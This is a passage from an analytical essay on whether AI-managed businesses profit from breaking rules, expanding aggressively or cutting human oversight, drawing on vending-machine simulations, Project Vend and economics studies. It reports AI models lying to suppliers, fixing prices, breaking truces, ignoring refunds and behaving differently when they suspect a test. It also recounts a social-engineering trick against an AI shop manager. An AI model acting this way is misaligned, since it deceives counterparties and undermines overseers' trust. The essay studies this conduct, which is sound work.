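In July, Opus 5 played ruthlessly and finished a close second over six Arena games, about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, or agreements to stop undercutting, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across the six games, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's $655. These figures come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which also reports that Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails.

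The winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, also behaved badly. Сизов describes how it persuaded its rivals, which were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, to sell them for at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

In September, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with $15,515 and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and was the first GPT model the lab had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that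 it invented the number.

Astra, the honest model, led Sol, the dishonest one, by $1,087, but the benchmark leaves out computing fees, which were $810 a run for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces the lead to about $380. An owner choosing between the two would hardly notice that difference, and it is smaller than the margin of error on Astra's balance alone, which is over $1,000.

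By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken both with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Fable 5.2 suspected throughout that it was being tested. It recalled the paper about the benchmark, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, and ordered too little to get wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods, and kept poor track of its affairs. Andon Labs said that fear of taking risks explained only part of the low score. The article does not report how honestly Gemini 4 Carbon behaved, so its first place does not support either side.

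### Why the ranking cannot separate restraint from skill

A model's final balance mixes at least three things:

*balance = skill + money from broken rules + luck*

Playing alone, Opus 4.7 finished $3,413 ahead of GPT-5.5. This gap doesn't show how much breaking rules earned, because two models usually differ in skill and luck as well. If the two are equally skilled and luck played no part, breaking rules was worth $3,413. If Opus 4.7 is the better bargainer, breaking rules may have been worth nothing. If Opus 4.7 is otherwise the weaker manager, it could even have been worth $5,000.

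Averaging over more models doesn't show whether fewer restrictions earn more. The six models in the table that lied to suppliers averaged $10,723 when operating alone, and the three that did not averaged $10,886. This small difference doesn't establish that lying has no effect, because all three truthful models come from OpenAI and five of the six that lied come from its competitors, so the comparison is mostly between developers. Honesty towards suppliers is also only one restriction, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts as truthful here, tricked its fellow machine owners.

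Comparing models from the same developer seems fairer. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but a rule against lying could explain little of what Andon Labs lists as going wrong. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including over $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. It priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price up after sales stopped, calling this premium positioning, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

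Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and false quotes may have helped it, but this item on the list is ambiguous. Opus 4.8 did much better when the lab lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". The lab attributes this to the model filling its working memory less often and so remembering more of its business. If that is right, part of the gap between the models came from a bad setting rather than from Opus 4.8's good behaviour.

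Models' skill has also improved quickly. The best Grok balance rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7 within months. Across all developers' leading models, the best balance had been rising by about $822 a month. A restriction that cost a firm a few hundred dollars a run would be hard to detect among differences this large, and the firm could recover the loss by waiting a few weeks for a better model.

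Some kinds of misconduct, such as collusion, are also impossible when a model plays alone. In the Arena, Opus 5 started or entered a price-fixing deal in every one of its six games. Opus 5.5 weighed up such deals some thirty times and turned down each one. That refusal cannot explain why Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5 when playing alone.

The ranking from solo runs sometimes reverses in the Arena, which is closer to a market. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 when each ran alone but lost to it head to head. Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by about $1,560 alone and trailed it in competition. Grok 4.7 was $1,302 ahead of Opus 5.5 alone and $164 behind it in the Arena. In each pair, the model with the worse record of conduct did relatively better without rivals. Three pairs, one of them separated by only $164, are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they are some evidence against the view that ruthlessness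 helps more under competition. GPT-6 Sol's win in September doesn't offset that evidence, because all three models in that round lied to suppliers, so the round didn't compare honest models with dishonest ones.

Another difficulty is that a model can behave well without having a restriction. Opus 4.8 once declined to fix prices because it thought doing so was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs observed that its refusals seemed to come from fear of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 may have been trying to avoid a penalty that the simulation didn't contain. If so, any effect of refusing on its score came from a wrong guess about penalties rather than from a principle.

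Other models made the opposite guess. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. It might treat real customers better, so how often a model cheats in the simulation is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real shop.

### What single rules are worth

Estimating what a single rule costs is more informative than comparing whole models. Refunds are the easiest case. Andon Labs estimates that refusing them was worth at most about $424 per run, roughly 6% of Opus 5's Arena balance or 4% of what it made alone.

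The true figure is probably lower. If the $655 that GPT-5.6 Sol paid in refunds covers the same six games, it comes to about $109 a game, compared with about $1.40 for Opus 5. Matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would then have cost Opus 5 about $108 more a game, or a different amount if its customers had more to complain about. Even the full $424 is only about equal to the margin by which Opus 5 lost. So in a market where customers never stay away because of unpaid refunds, a rule to pay them costs a few percent of the year's money at most.

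Lies to suppliers could be worth much more, because a shop keeps only the small difference between what it pays and what it charges. In the July round, drinks bought at $1.50 sold for $2.15, a margin of 65 cents. An invented quote that cut the purchase price by 10% would raise the margin to 80 cents, an increase of 23%. Opus 5.5 got a larger discount at least once. It was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price.

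It is hard to know what an honest manager would have paid. The $1.00 in that email was the discount Opus 5.5 had requested from its old supplier, which refused. It could have asked the new supplier for the same price without claiming that anyone had offered it, and the new supplier might still have agreed. Andon Labs found that the top models get good prices either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers, neither of which requires lying. GPT-6 Astra's result makes it likely that a skilled manager can achieve most of the same gains honestly. Nobody has measured how much more a false quote adds, and this is the biggest unknown in *r* for a business like this one.

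For cartels, it is unclear even whether a restriction raises or lowers a firm's earnings. A price agreement that holds raises everyone's margin, before any antitrust fine. In the Arena, though, customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so a seller outside the agreement can charge slightly less than the fixed price and take most of the trade. GPT-5.6 Sol did this while party to an agreement, giving up one cent of margin to win Opus 5's water customers. A firm with a rule against collusion can undercut the others openly, without breaking a promise. GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude, may have benefited in this way when it finished ahead of Fable 5. A rule against price fixing would then be profitable as long as other firms kept trying to fix prices. It would reduce earnings mainly where a cartel could not work without the restricted firm and would have lasted if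 that firm had joined.

### An experiment that would settle it

An experiment could remove skill from the comparison by testing only GPT-6 Sol, which lies to suppliers and is cheap to run. Half the runs would have an extra rule, such as never stating a price that no supplier has quoted. The suppliers, the weather and the order in which customers arrive would stay the same. The difference between the two average balances would be the value of lying to suppliers for that model in that market.

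A written rule against lying may not be enough. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing, even in a simulation, and then proposed it later in the same run. The experimenters would need a program that compares each outgoing email with the quotes the model has received and blocks any email that misstates them. They should also check how often the unrestricted half lies, because if it rarely does, the two halves will show no difference and the experiment can't measure the effect of lying.

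Five runs would be far too few. The margins of error for the ten leading models in September averaged about $1,200. If those figures are standard deviations, an experiment would need about 125 runs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $424. If they are standard errors for averages of five runs, it would need nearly 630 on each side. At $104 a run, the experiment would cost between about $26,000 and $131,000, which is modest given how much of the argument about AI-run firms depends on the answer. Giving both sides the same weather and suppliers should reduce the cost.

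Repeating the test with other rules, one at a time, would show how much each affects earnings. Running it in the Arena with different proportions of honest and dishonest competitors would show whether lying earns less as it becomes common, as it does in the trust game with suppliers and credit. The experimenters could also let suppliers share information, so that a liar is exposed with a known probability, and raise that probability until lying is no longer profitable. A second simulated year would be worth adding, because with a known end on day 365, a model has no incentive to protect its reputation on day 364.

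### Sellers compared with themselves

Two studies outside the vending simulation come closer to this design. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to do better in simulated competition for an audience and compared their behaviour before and after. When the models learned to win customers, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

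The same models appear on both sides, so a difference in capability between developers' models can't explain the result. Skill is still a confounder, though, because the training presumably improved honest salesmanship too. Deception may account for all, some or none of the 6.3%. The figure also doesn't account for customers who later return the product or buy elsewhere.

The results from other audiences suggest that falsehood and success are only loosely linked. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. If success rose in proportion to falsehood, the gain in engagement should have been many times the gain in sales, but it was only slightly larger. Some of the falsehood may therefore be a by-product of training that improved results in other ways, much as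 wrong answers spread among Pilgrim and colleagues' agents because short answers used few resources.

The study does show that a developer can sell less constrained AI managers without meaning to. If it trains a model on sales figures alone, the model's restrictions can weaken even where keeping them would have cost the customer's firm very little.

The other comparison comes from a real market and shows a much larger difference. In its 2020 study of online platforms and digital advertising, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined how much revenue websites lose when they cannot use personal data to target advertisements. It used a trial in which Google had blocked tracking cookies for randomly chosen users. UK publishers earned about 70% less advertising revenue from users they could not target, while competing with publishers who could. The difference was not due to skill,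 because the publishers and their pages were the same in both cases.

A publisher whose AI manager had a rule against profiling readers would face a similar loss, because the rule takes away much of what advertisers pay for. A rule about refunds or supplier quotes doesn't change the product. How much a restriction costs depends heavily on whether it changes what the firm sells, so an average over all restrictions would be nearly meaningless.

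The CMA's figure also depends on what other publishers do, because advertisers could move their money to users they could still track. If no publisher could profile readers, advertisers would have nowhere better to spend much of that money, and each publisher would lose far less than 70%. The figure is therefore a good measure of what a publisher loses by choosing not to track readers when others do, which is what matters for market selection, but it overstates the loss from a rule that binds the whole industry. It also covers only the short run, before readers have had time to come to prefer sites that don't track them.

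### From extra money to extra growth

These figures are amounts of money or sales, while *r* is a growth rate. The restrained filter seller grows 10% a year by reinvesting its earnings. If refusing refunds raised its profit by 6%, and growth rose in proportion, it would grow 10.6% a year. The refund rule would therefore contribute at most about 0.6 percentage points to *r*.

A 6.3% gain in sales from deceptive marketing, by contrast, happens only once. The firm grows 6.3 points faster in the year it starts deceiving customers, then returns to its old rate unless it reinvests the extra profit or finds new ways to deceive. Spread over ten years, the gain adds about 0.6 points a year to growth, assuming deception produced all of it.

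To estimate the gain from lying to suppliers, suppose the firm spends $600,000 of its $1 million in sales on filters and makes a profit of $100,000. If false quotes cut its purchase prices by 1%, it saves $6,000, which raises profit by 6% and growth by about 0.6 points again. Lying alone would therefore add 3 points if it got prices 5% lower than honest haggling could, but nothing if a good negotiator could get the same prices honestly.

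In ordinary retail, *r* is probably between zero and about 3 points before penalties. The range is wide mostly because we don't know how much a firm gains from false quotes. To get the 2 points in the first example of the two filter sellers, a seller would need the full gain from refunds, the full gain from deceptive marketing, and purchase prices about 1.3% lower through lying. For a website that depends on targeted advertising, *r* could be many times larger, because a business that loses 70% of its advertising income may not survive.

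## Does expansion pay?

The restrained filter seller pays for growth out of last year's earnings, while the loose one also borrows to buy advertising and stock ahead of demand. The gain from this expansion, *x*, depends on what the extra money earns. If a firm borrows *L* dollars for every dollar of its own, pays interest at rate *i* and earns a return *R* on the borrowed money, then

*x = L × (R − i)*

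If the firm borrows 75 cents for every dollar of its own money at 6% interest and earns a 10% return, it grows 3 points a year faster, the figure used in the first example of the two sellers. If the extra stock and advertising return only 3%, it grows about 2 points a year slower. Its sales also jump when it first spends the loan, but only once.

*R* is the return on the extra dollars, which may be far below the firm's average return. Advertising, for example, returns less once it has reached the people looking for a filter and starts reaching people who recently bought one.

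### When a firm has to grow

Fixed costs are the most common reason to expand, and an AI-run firm has an unusual one, the bill for running its model. Suppose the model costs the filter seller $30,000 a year however much it sells, and the firm earns 13 cents on each dollar of sales before paying that bill. With sales of $1 million, it makes a profit of $100,000, or 10% of sales. With $2 million, the profit rises to 11.5% of sales. With $200,000, the firm loses $4,000, so it must grow or close.

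The Stockholm café is too small to break even, and running its AI model often costs as much as customers spend. Computing also accounted for about $2,800 of the nearly $3,200 that seven AI models lost in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour test. The pressure to grow will ease if computing becomes cheaper, and it is weaker for firms whose computing costs rise with the number of orders.

Network effects create a stronger pressure to expand. Davidsson's *Growing Profitable or Growing from Profits* gives eBay and Facebook as examples of services that become more valuable to each user as others join. Sellers go where the buyers are, so the second-largest marketplace may get little business however well its manager runs it. A cautious manager can lose such a market for good, so it may be sensible to accept years of losses to win it.

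Few firms benefit from network effects, where each new customer makes the product more useful to the others. An article from the Queensland University of Technology criticises people who urge start-ups to grow fast for treating the network effects behind a few famous companies as universal. It adds that numerous studies have failed to show a strong link between growth and profitability. For example, someone who buys filters from a shop gains nothing when her neighbour shops there too. The shop does get wholesale discounts as it grows, but these level off once its orders are large.

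Expansion can also pay by giving a firm control of something its rivals need. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 planned to gain this kind of control by becoming its rivals' wholesaler.

### Growth that owners would not choose

Economists have long suspected managers of expanding firms beyond the size that is best for the owners. William Baumol argued in 1959 that managers pursue sales once profits are high enough to satisfy shareholders. Robin Marris argued in 1964 that they pursue growth until the share price falls so low that a takeover threatens their jobs.

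Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, explains why managers might expand a firm even when expansion doesn't pay. Growth gives them more resources to control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a growing firm has more senior posts to offer as promotions. The temptation is greatest in firms with a lot of free cash flow, the cash left after funding every project worth more than it costs. Managers can return this cash to shareholders, but many spend it on projects that aren't worth the cost.

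Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and profits rose with them. Demand then fell and exploration became more expensive, so the industry needed to shrink, but the companies kept exploring. Estimates of what they got back ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought businesses they did not know how to run. Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought an office equipment maker. Average returns were high while returns on new spending were poor, so the companies' overall profits were a misleading measure of whether expansion paid.

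Yet this spending made the companies bigger than they would otherwise have been. A dollar invested badly may still add 60 or 90 cents of assets to a firm, while a dollar paid out as a dividend adds nothing. Expansion can therefore raise a firm's market share while making its owners poorer, as long as the old business generates cash. According to Jensen, competition disciplines managers less in firms with unusually high profits, and the threat of takeover ended the oil companies' spending. Shareholders gained more than $17 billion from three of the resulting mergers.

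Jensen also recommends debt as a check on managers. Debt restrains a manager when the firm pays the borrowed money out to shareholders, because the manager must then use future cash to pay interest instead of spending it on growth. This is consistent with the idea that expansionist managers borrow more, since a manager that keeps the borrowed money has more to spend.

An AI manager has no salary, promotion or social standing to gain from a larger firm, so most of these motives disappear, but an owner can restore a similar one with a careless instruction. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an AI manager that was given a working iPhone app, $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." After 24 hours the app had gone from 61 users to 66 with no new revenue. The experiment lost $447, of which the manager spent $99.50 and the rest presumably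 went on computing. An owner who dislikes such a result can rewrite the instruction in a minute, which is far quicker than a takeover.

Expansion may make an AI manager harder for the owner to replace, by making the firm more dependent on it. Shleifer and Vishny argue in *Management entrenchment* that chief executives grow their firms in directions that suit their own talents, because this widens the gap between what the firm earns under them and what it would earn under a successor. An AI manager could have the same effect without intending it, by adding products that only its own records and tools can handle. No AI-run firm is yet big enough to show whether this happens.

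### How much to stake

Even an owner who wants only growth can have a manager that expands too aggressively. The mathematician John Kelly worked out why in 1956 by studying a gambler who bets repeatedly at favourable odds.

Let a firm stake a fraction *f* of its capital on expansion each round. With probability *p* the expansion succeeds and earns a profit equal to the stake. Otherwise the firm loses the stake. After *n* rounds with *k* successes, the firm has multiplied its capital by (1 + *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *f*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>. Over many rounds the share of successes approaches *p*, so the growth rate per round approaches

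*g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)*

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. If expansions succeed 60% of the time, the best stake is 20% of capital.

| Share of capital staked each round | Long-run growth per round | Growth in average size per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 4% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 40% | −0.2% | 8% |

Each expansion earns an average profit of 20 cents per dollar staked. The firm that stakes 40% of its capital still shrinks in the long run, because a 40% loss more than cancels a 40% gain. If it wins one round and loses the next, it has 84% of its original capital (1.4 × 0.6). The firm that stakes 20% has 96% after the same two rounds.

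In this example, the sign of *x* depends on how much the cautious manager stakes. Raising the stake from 10% to 20% adds half a point of growth per round, while raising it from 20% to 40% subtracts more than two points. Overconfidence alone can lead a manager to stake 40%. A manager that believes expansions succeed 70% of the time will calculate that 40% is the ideal stake. If the true figure is 60%, its firm does slightly worse than one that never expands.

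Real expansions differ from these bets because a failed one usually leaves some stock to sell, and nobody knows the odds this exactly. The 20% figure is therefore no guide for a filter seller. But as long as expansion can fail and the firm has to bear the loss, expanding beyond some level slows growth.

### Why the largest firm may be a lucky one

In the last column of the table, however, average size keeps rising with the stake. After 100 rounds, firms that stake 40% have grown to about 2,200 times their starting size on average, against 50 times for firms that stake 20%. A few extremely lucky firms produce the high average at 40%, where the median firm has shrunk by 22%. The median firm staking 20% has grown to more than seven times its starting size.

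These lucky firms are also the ones people notice. If 100 firms of each kind play 20 rounds, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the firms staking 40% wins 17 or more, which makes it at least 66 times its original size. A firm staking 20% could reach only 38 times its original size even if it won all 20. So the largest firm is very probably one that expanded too aggressively, although the typical firm of that kind has lost 5% of its capital and the typical cautious firm has gained 50%. Owners who copied the market leader would spread a losing policy.

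Some economists have argued that over-confident investors survive as a group because a few become rich enough to make up for the rest. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that this argument works only if there are infinitely many investors. With any fixed number, nobody stays lucky forever, so the group's share of wealth eventually falls to almost nothing.

"Eventually" can be a long time, though. By a rough calculation, with 100 firms of each kind, the largest firm is more likely than not to be an over-expander until about round 500. If a round is a month, that is over 40 years, and new over-expanders would enter the market throughout. But if over-expanders run the same AI model and make the same bets, they win and lose together, as loose firms that share the same tricks do, and the whole group shrinks like its typical member.

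Investors can also escape Kelly's limit by owning many firms. If an investor splits her capital equally among 100 independent firms, has each stake 40% of its capital, and rebalances after every round, her total grows by nearly 8% a round, because a loss in one firm is small compared with the whole. She would want her managers to expand much more aggressively than the owner of a single firm would. This may matter for AI-run firms, since one company can own and run many of them.

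Limited liability also encourages over-expansion by letting owners pass some of their losses to creditors. For example, an expansion that costs $200,000 and has an equal chance of returning $380,000 or nothing loses $10,000 on average. But if the firm puts in $100,000 and borrows the rest without interest, the owner gains $180,000 on success and loses $100,000 on failure, for an average gain of $40,000. The lender loses $50,000 on average.

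A lender who understood the plan would ask for $200,000 back if it succeeded. The owner would then expect to lose the $10,000 herself, so she would turn the plan down. Creditors therefore subsidise expansion only when they don't see the risk. Suppliers who ship on credit and customers who pay in advance are more likely to miss it than a bank that reads the accounts.

### Which firms last

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from economists who used to argue that competition leaves only the firms that maximise profit. In its model, a firm has a stock of capital and uncertain earnings, its owners withdraw dividends, and it fails when the capital runs out. A profit-maximising firm maximises the expected total of its dividends, with later dividends counting for less.

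The best policy for such a firm is to pay its owners nothing until its capital reaches a certain level, then pay out everything above that level. Beyond this point, a dollar kept in the firm as protection against bankruptcy is worth less to the owners than a dollar in hand. But because the firm never keeps more than this amount, it is certain to eventually have a run of bad luck long enough to bankrupt it.

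A firm that pays a steady dividend below its average earnings can last forever. If its earnings average *m* a year with variance *s*, it pays out *w* a year, and it starts with capital *y*, its chance of never failing is

*1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)*

Suppose the filter seller earns an average of $100,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and pays its owner $50,000 a year. It has a 63% chance of surviving forever if it starts with $400,000, and an 86% chance if it starts with $800,000. If it pays out the full $100,000 a year, the chance is zero.

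Dutta and Radner show that investors may still fund firms that hold back dividends, because a highly productive firm can pay them the going rate of return and have money left to build reserves. As new firms keep entering, the share of firms in business that maximise dividends shrinks towards zero.

This result, in which the survivors hold more capital, only partly favours expansionist managers. Keeping resources in the firm helps it survive, but gambling with them doesn't. In the simplest version of the model, the policy with the best chance of survival is to pay no dividends and choose the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, which is closer to hoarding than to expansion. An owner has little use for a manager that never pays her, but an instruction to maximise the bank balance, like the one in Vending-Bench 2, rewards withholding dividends unless someone adds a rule about them.

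Dutta and Radner concede that takeovers could limit hoarding. Their results for firms that compete for customers were only preliminary, and did not guarantee that the profit maximisers would either survive or fail.

In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked a similar question about investors, and their *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) summarises the answer. If one investor's rule gives her share of total wealth a higher expected growth rate than anyone else's, she ends up owning everything. The long-run growth rate matters here, not growth in average size. To achieve the highest rate, she must save as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone does and divide her savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. In Kelly's example that means putting 60% of capital on success and 40% on failure, which has the same effect as staking 20% on success.

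A firm that reinvests more can outgrow one that bets better. Say one firm stakes the ideal 20% of its capital each round but pays out 3%, while another stakes 30% and pays out nothing. The first shrinks by about 1% a round and the second grows by 1.5%, so the firm with worse judgement takes over the market. Blume and Easley found that something similar can happen among investors who can't bet directly on every outcome. Over-optimistic investors bid up asset prices, and careful ones respond by saving less and eventually disappear.

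### Growth first or profit first

Evidence from ordinary firms suggests that early expansion is usually a bad sign. *Growing profitable or growing from profits* (Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons, 2009) used two large datasets that followed firms over time to compare very profitable firms that were growing slowly with fast-growing firms that did not have high profits. The profitable firms were more likely to achieve both high growth and high profits later, and the fast-growing ones were more likely to end up with neither. According to a later talk, *Tillväxt + Lönsamhet* (Davidsson, 2022), the firms were Australian and Swedish, and the two observations were one to three years apart.

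The finding has held up well. Ben-Hafaïedh and Hamelin repeated the analysis in 2022 on about 650,000 small and medium-sized European firms, close to 40% of all such firms in the EU. According to Davidsson's talk, they got the same result in each of 28 countries, and across industries, firm sizes and ages. FORRT's *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, a catalogue of replications, adds that the pattern lasted over a longer period and that a firm's initial strategy affected its later path.

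This is the best evidence here against a large *x*, because it comes from so many real firms, but it has two weaknesses as a test of expansion. The highly profitable firms may have had good products or skilled managers, and so would have done well under either policy. The studies also classify firms by how fast they grew, not by how hard their managers tried to grow. A firm that spent heavily on advertising and won no customers would count as slow-growing.

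The outcome they measure also differs from market share. A firm that doubles in size in two years and then stagnates counts as a poor performer, but it may remain larger than a firm that started with profits and grew steadily. Averages over hundreds of thousands of small firms are also weak evidence about the rare business with strong network effects. In *Why companies should focus on profits before growth*, Davidsson accepts that a profitable firm that isn't growing may be missing an opportunity. He advises firms to pursue profit first and then growth, which the restrained filter seller already does by paying for growth out of earnings.

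### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Make Me a Million-Bench, the 77-hour test in which all fifteen businesses lost money, provides direct evidence about AI managers. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first when Andon Labs published the results on 5 December 2026. It spent the least and lost about $89 per business without making a sale. Claude Fable 5.2 spent the most, made 11 of the 12 sales and lost about $203 per business.

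Some of the detail is more favourable to expansion. Fable's five businesses spent about $1,711 and took in $698, or 41 cents for each dollar spent, compared with 9 cents for Gemini 4 Neon's. Most of Fable's revenue came from two businesses. Energy-code reports for builders took in $316 after spending about $450, and same-day funeral programmes took in $338 after spending about $841. The funeral business spent more but earned less per dollar, so higher spending under the same manager did not guarantee a better return.

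Fable's main weakness was turning visitors into buyers. All 12 sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's bought something. According to Faisal, the rate for a typical business run by people is about 4%. At that rate, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640. Not counting the cost of filling the extra orders, Fable would then have lost about $14 per business and beaten Astra. So whether *x* was positive or negative in this test depended on selling skill, which is improving quickly.

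Even a skilled manager would have struggled to show a return in 77 hours. Fable spent about $156 for every sale and received $63, so a customer would have to order at least twice more, without further advertising, to cover the cost of finding them. A builder might well need another energy report the next month, but the test was over by then. The results also count spending on a new website as a loss, although the business could use the site for years. If managers are judged only on losses and have three days to recover them, the best plan is to spend nothing, and Astra came close to doing that. These models could not make expansion pay within days, but the test was too short to show whether the same spending would have paid within a year.

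A better test would run the same model with two different growth budgets for at least a year, then value the customers and stock left at the end. It would need many businesses under each budget, since a few lucky ones could dominate the average.

For an ordinary retailer that already reinvests its earnings, *x* is probably between about −2 and 3 points a year. Reaching the top of that range requires extra spending that keeps earning 10% on money borrowed at 6%, which gets harder as rivals also expand, bidding up the price of advertising and pushing down the price of filters. Reinvesting earnings adds more growth than this, since the restrained seller grows 10% a year by reinvesting everything and would grow about 5% if it paid out half. In a market with strong network effects, *x* could be many times larger, because a cautious firm may have no market left by the time it has saved enough to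 expand.

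## Does less human oversight pay?

The restrained manager at the filter seller holds any contract above $5,000 until the owner has read it, while the loose manager signs without waiting. The gain from cutting this oversight, *o*, is what the firm saves on checks minus what it loses to mistakes the checks would have caught.

Human review costs a firm more than the reviewer's wages. A price change held until the afternoon earns nothing extra that morning, a supplier may sell the stock to someone else while an order waits for approval, and reviewers sometimes block good decisions. But they can also catch ordinary errors, fraud by customers or suppliers, and unlawful acts. Unless the law requires a person to decide, an owner should weigh all these costs and benefits when choosing whether to keep a check. The growth difference counts fines and lost trust in the expected penalty, *c*, so *o* covers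 only the direct losses.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a decision is bad, *d* the share of bad decisions that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a bad decision, and *C* the full cost of checking one decision. The check is worth keeping while

*p × d × L > C*

The table applies this rule to two of the filter seller's decisions, with invented figures.

| | Routine price change | $60,000 supply contract |
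|---|---|---|
| Chance the decision is bad (*p*) | 2% | 5% |
| Share of bad decisions caught (*d*) | 50% | 60% |
| Loss from a bad decision (*L*) | $100 | $20,000 |
| **Expected saving** | **$1** | **$600** |
| Reviewer's time | $2 | $80 |
| Delay and missed deals | $1 | $120 |
| Good decisions blocked | about $0 | $60 |
| **Cost of the check (*C*)** | **$3** | **$260** |

The contract column is based on the assumptions that a good contract earns $3,000, that 4% of deals fall through while the owner reads the contract, and that she wrongly turns down about 2%.

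Checking a price change loses the firm $2, and checking a contract gains it $340. If the firm makes 5,000 price changes and signs ten contracts a year, checking every price change costs it $10,000 and checking every contract earns it $3,400. The firm grows 10% a year by reinvesting a profit of $100,000, so checking price changes lowers its growth rate by about 1 percentage point and checking contracts raises it by about a third of a point.

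The sign of *o* therefore depends on what the restrained firm checks. A firm with no checks grows about 0.7 points faster than one that requires approval for everything, but about 0.3 points slower than one that requires it only for contracts. The restrained filter seller, with its $5,000 limit, is close to the contracts-only firm. The loose seller would gain a full point by signing contracts faster, as in the first example of the two firms, only if waiting for approval slowed growth much more than it does here.

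### Better managers and faster deals

As AI managers improve, *p* falls. With the other figures unchanged, the contract check stops being worth its cost once fewer than about 2.2% of contracts are bad. That could happen sooner, because a better manager's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. If the owner catches only 20% of the bad contracts, the check isn't worth its cost even when 5% of contracts are bad.

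She may also trust a better manager with larger contracts, which raises *L*. But missing a larger contract also costs more. If everything except her reading time grows tenfold, the break-even chance of a bad contract falls only from 2.2% to 1.6%.

A human reviewer can make decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. But most of those experiments asked for a joint answer, whereas an owner with a veto only has to recognise the occasional disastrous decision. She may therefore improve the results even after the AI has become better at buying than she is.

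A human overseer's time becomes a larger share of the cost as AI gets cheaper. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compared AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The models were roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper, but the time experts needed to review the work and redo the failures cancelled most of this advantage.

Faster trading partners, as in Critch's production web, would weaken the case for checks more quickly than better managers would. In the example, the contract check costs more than it saves once over about 15% of deals fall through while the owner reads the contract. The owner can partly avoid these losses by approving a maximum price and quantity in advance and letting the manager sign any contract within those limits.

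### Project Vend and the newsroom trial

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, and the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts when customers pressed for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

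A person approving each price would have caught many of these mistakes, but approving prices doesn't prevent missed opportunities. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, so a reviewer would have had no proposed sale to approve.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, after the company installed newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures. It had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which raised prices and lengthened waits. The shop still did better, but because the models also changed, it is impossible to say how much the procedures contributed.

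An AI supervisor helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Such checks cost almost nothing, but they catch few mistakes when the reviewer has the same weaknesses as the manager.

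People kept control of the final purchase throughout. At one of the seven office vending machines described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile on the office chat system and persuaded the AI manager to resell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a person still had to place the order. If a purchase check costs $3, preventing the loss of one $1,000 laptop pays for more than 300 checks.

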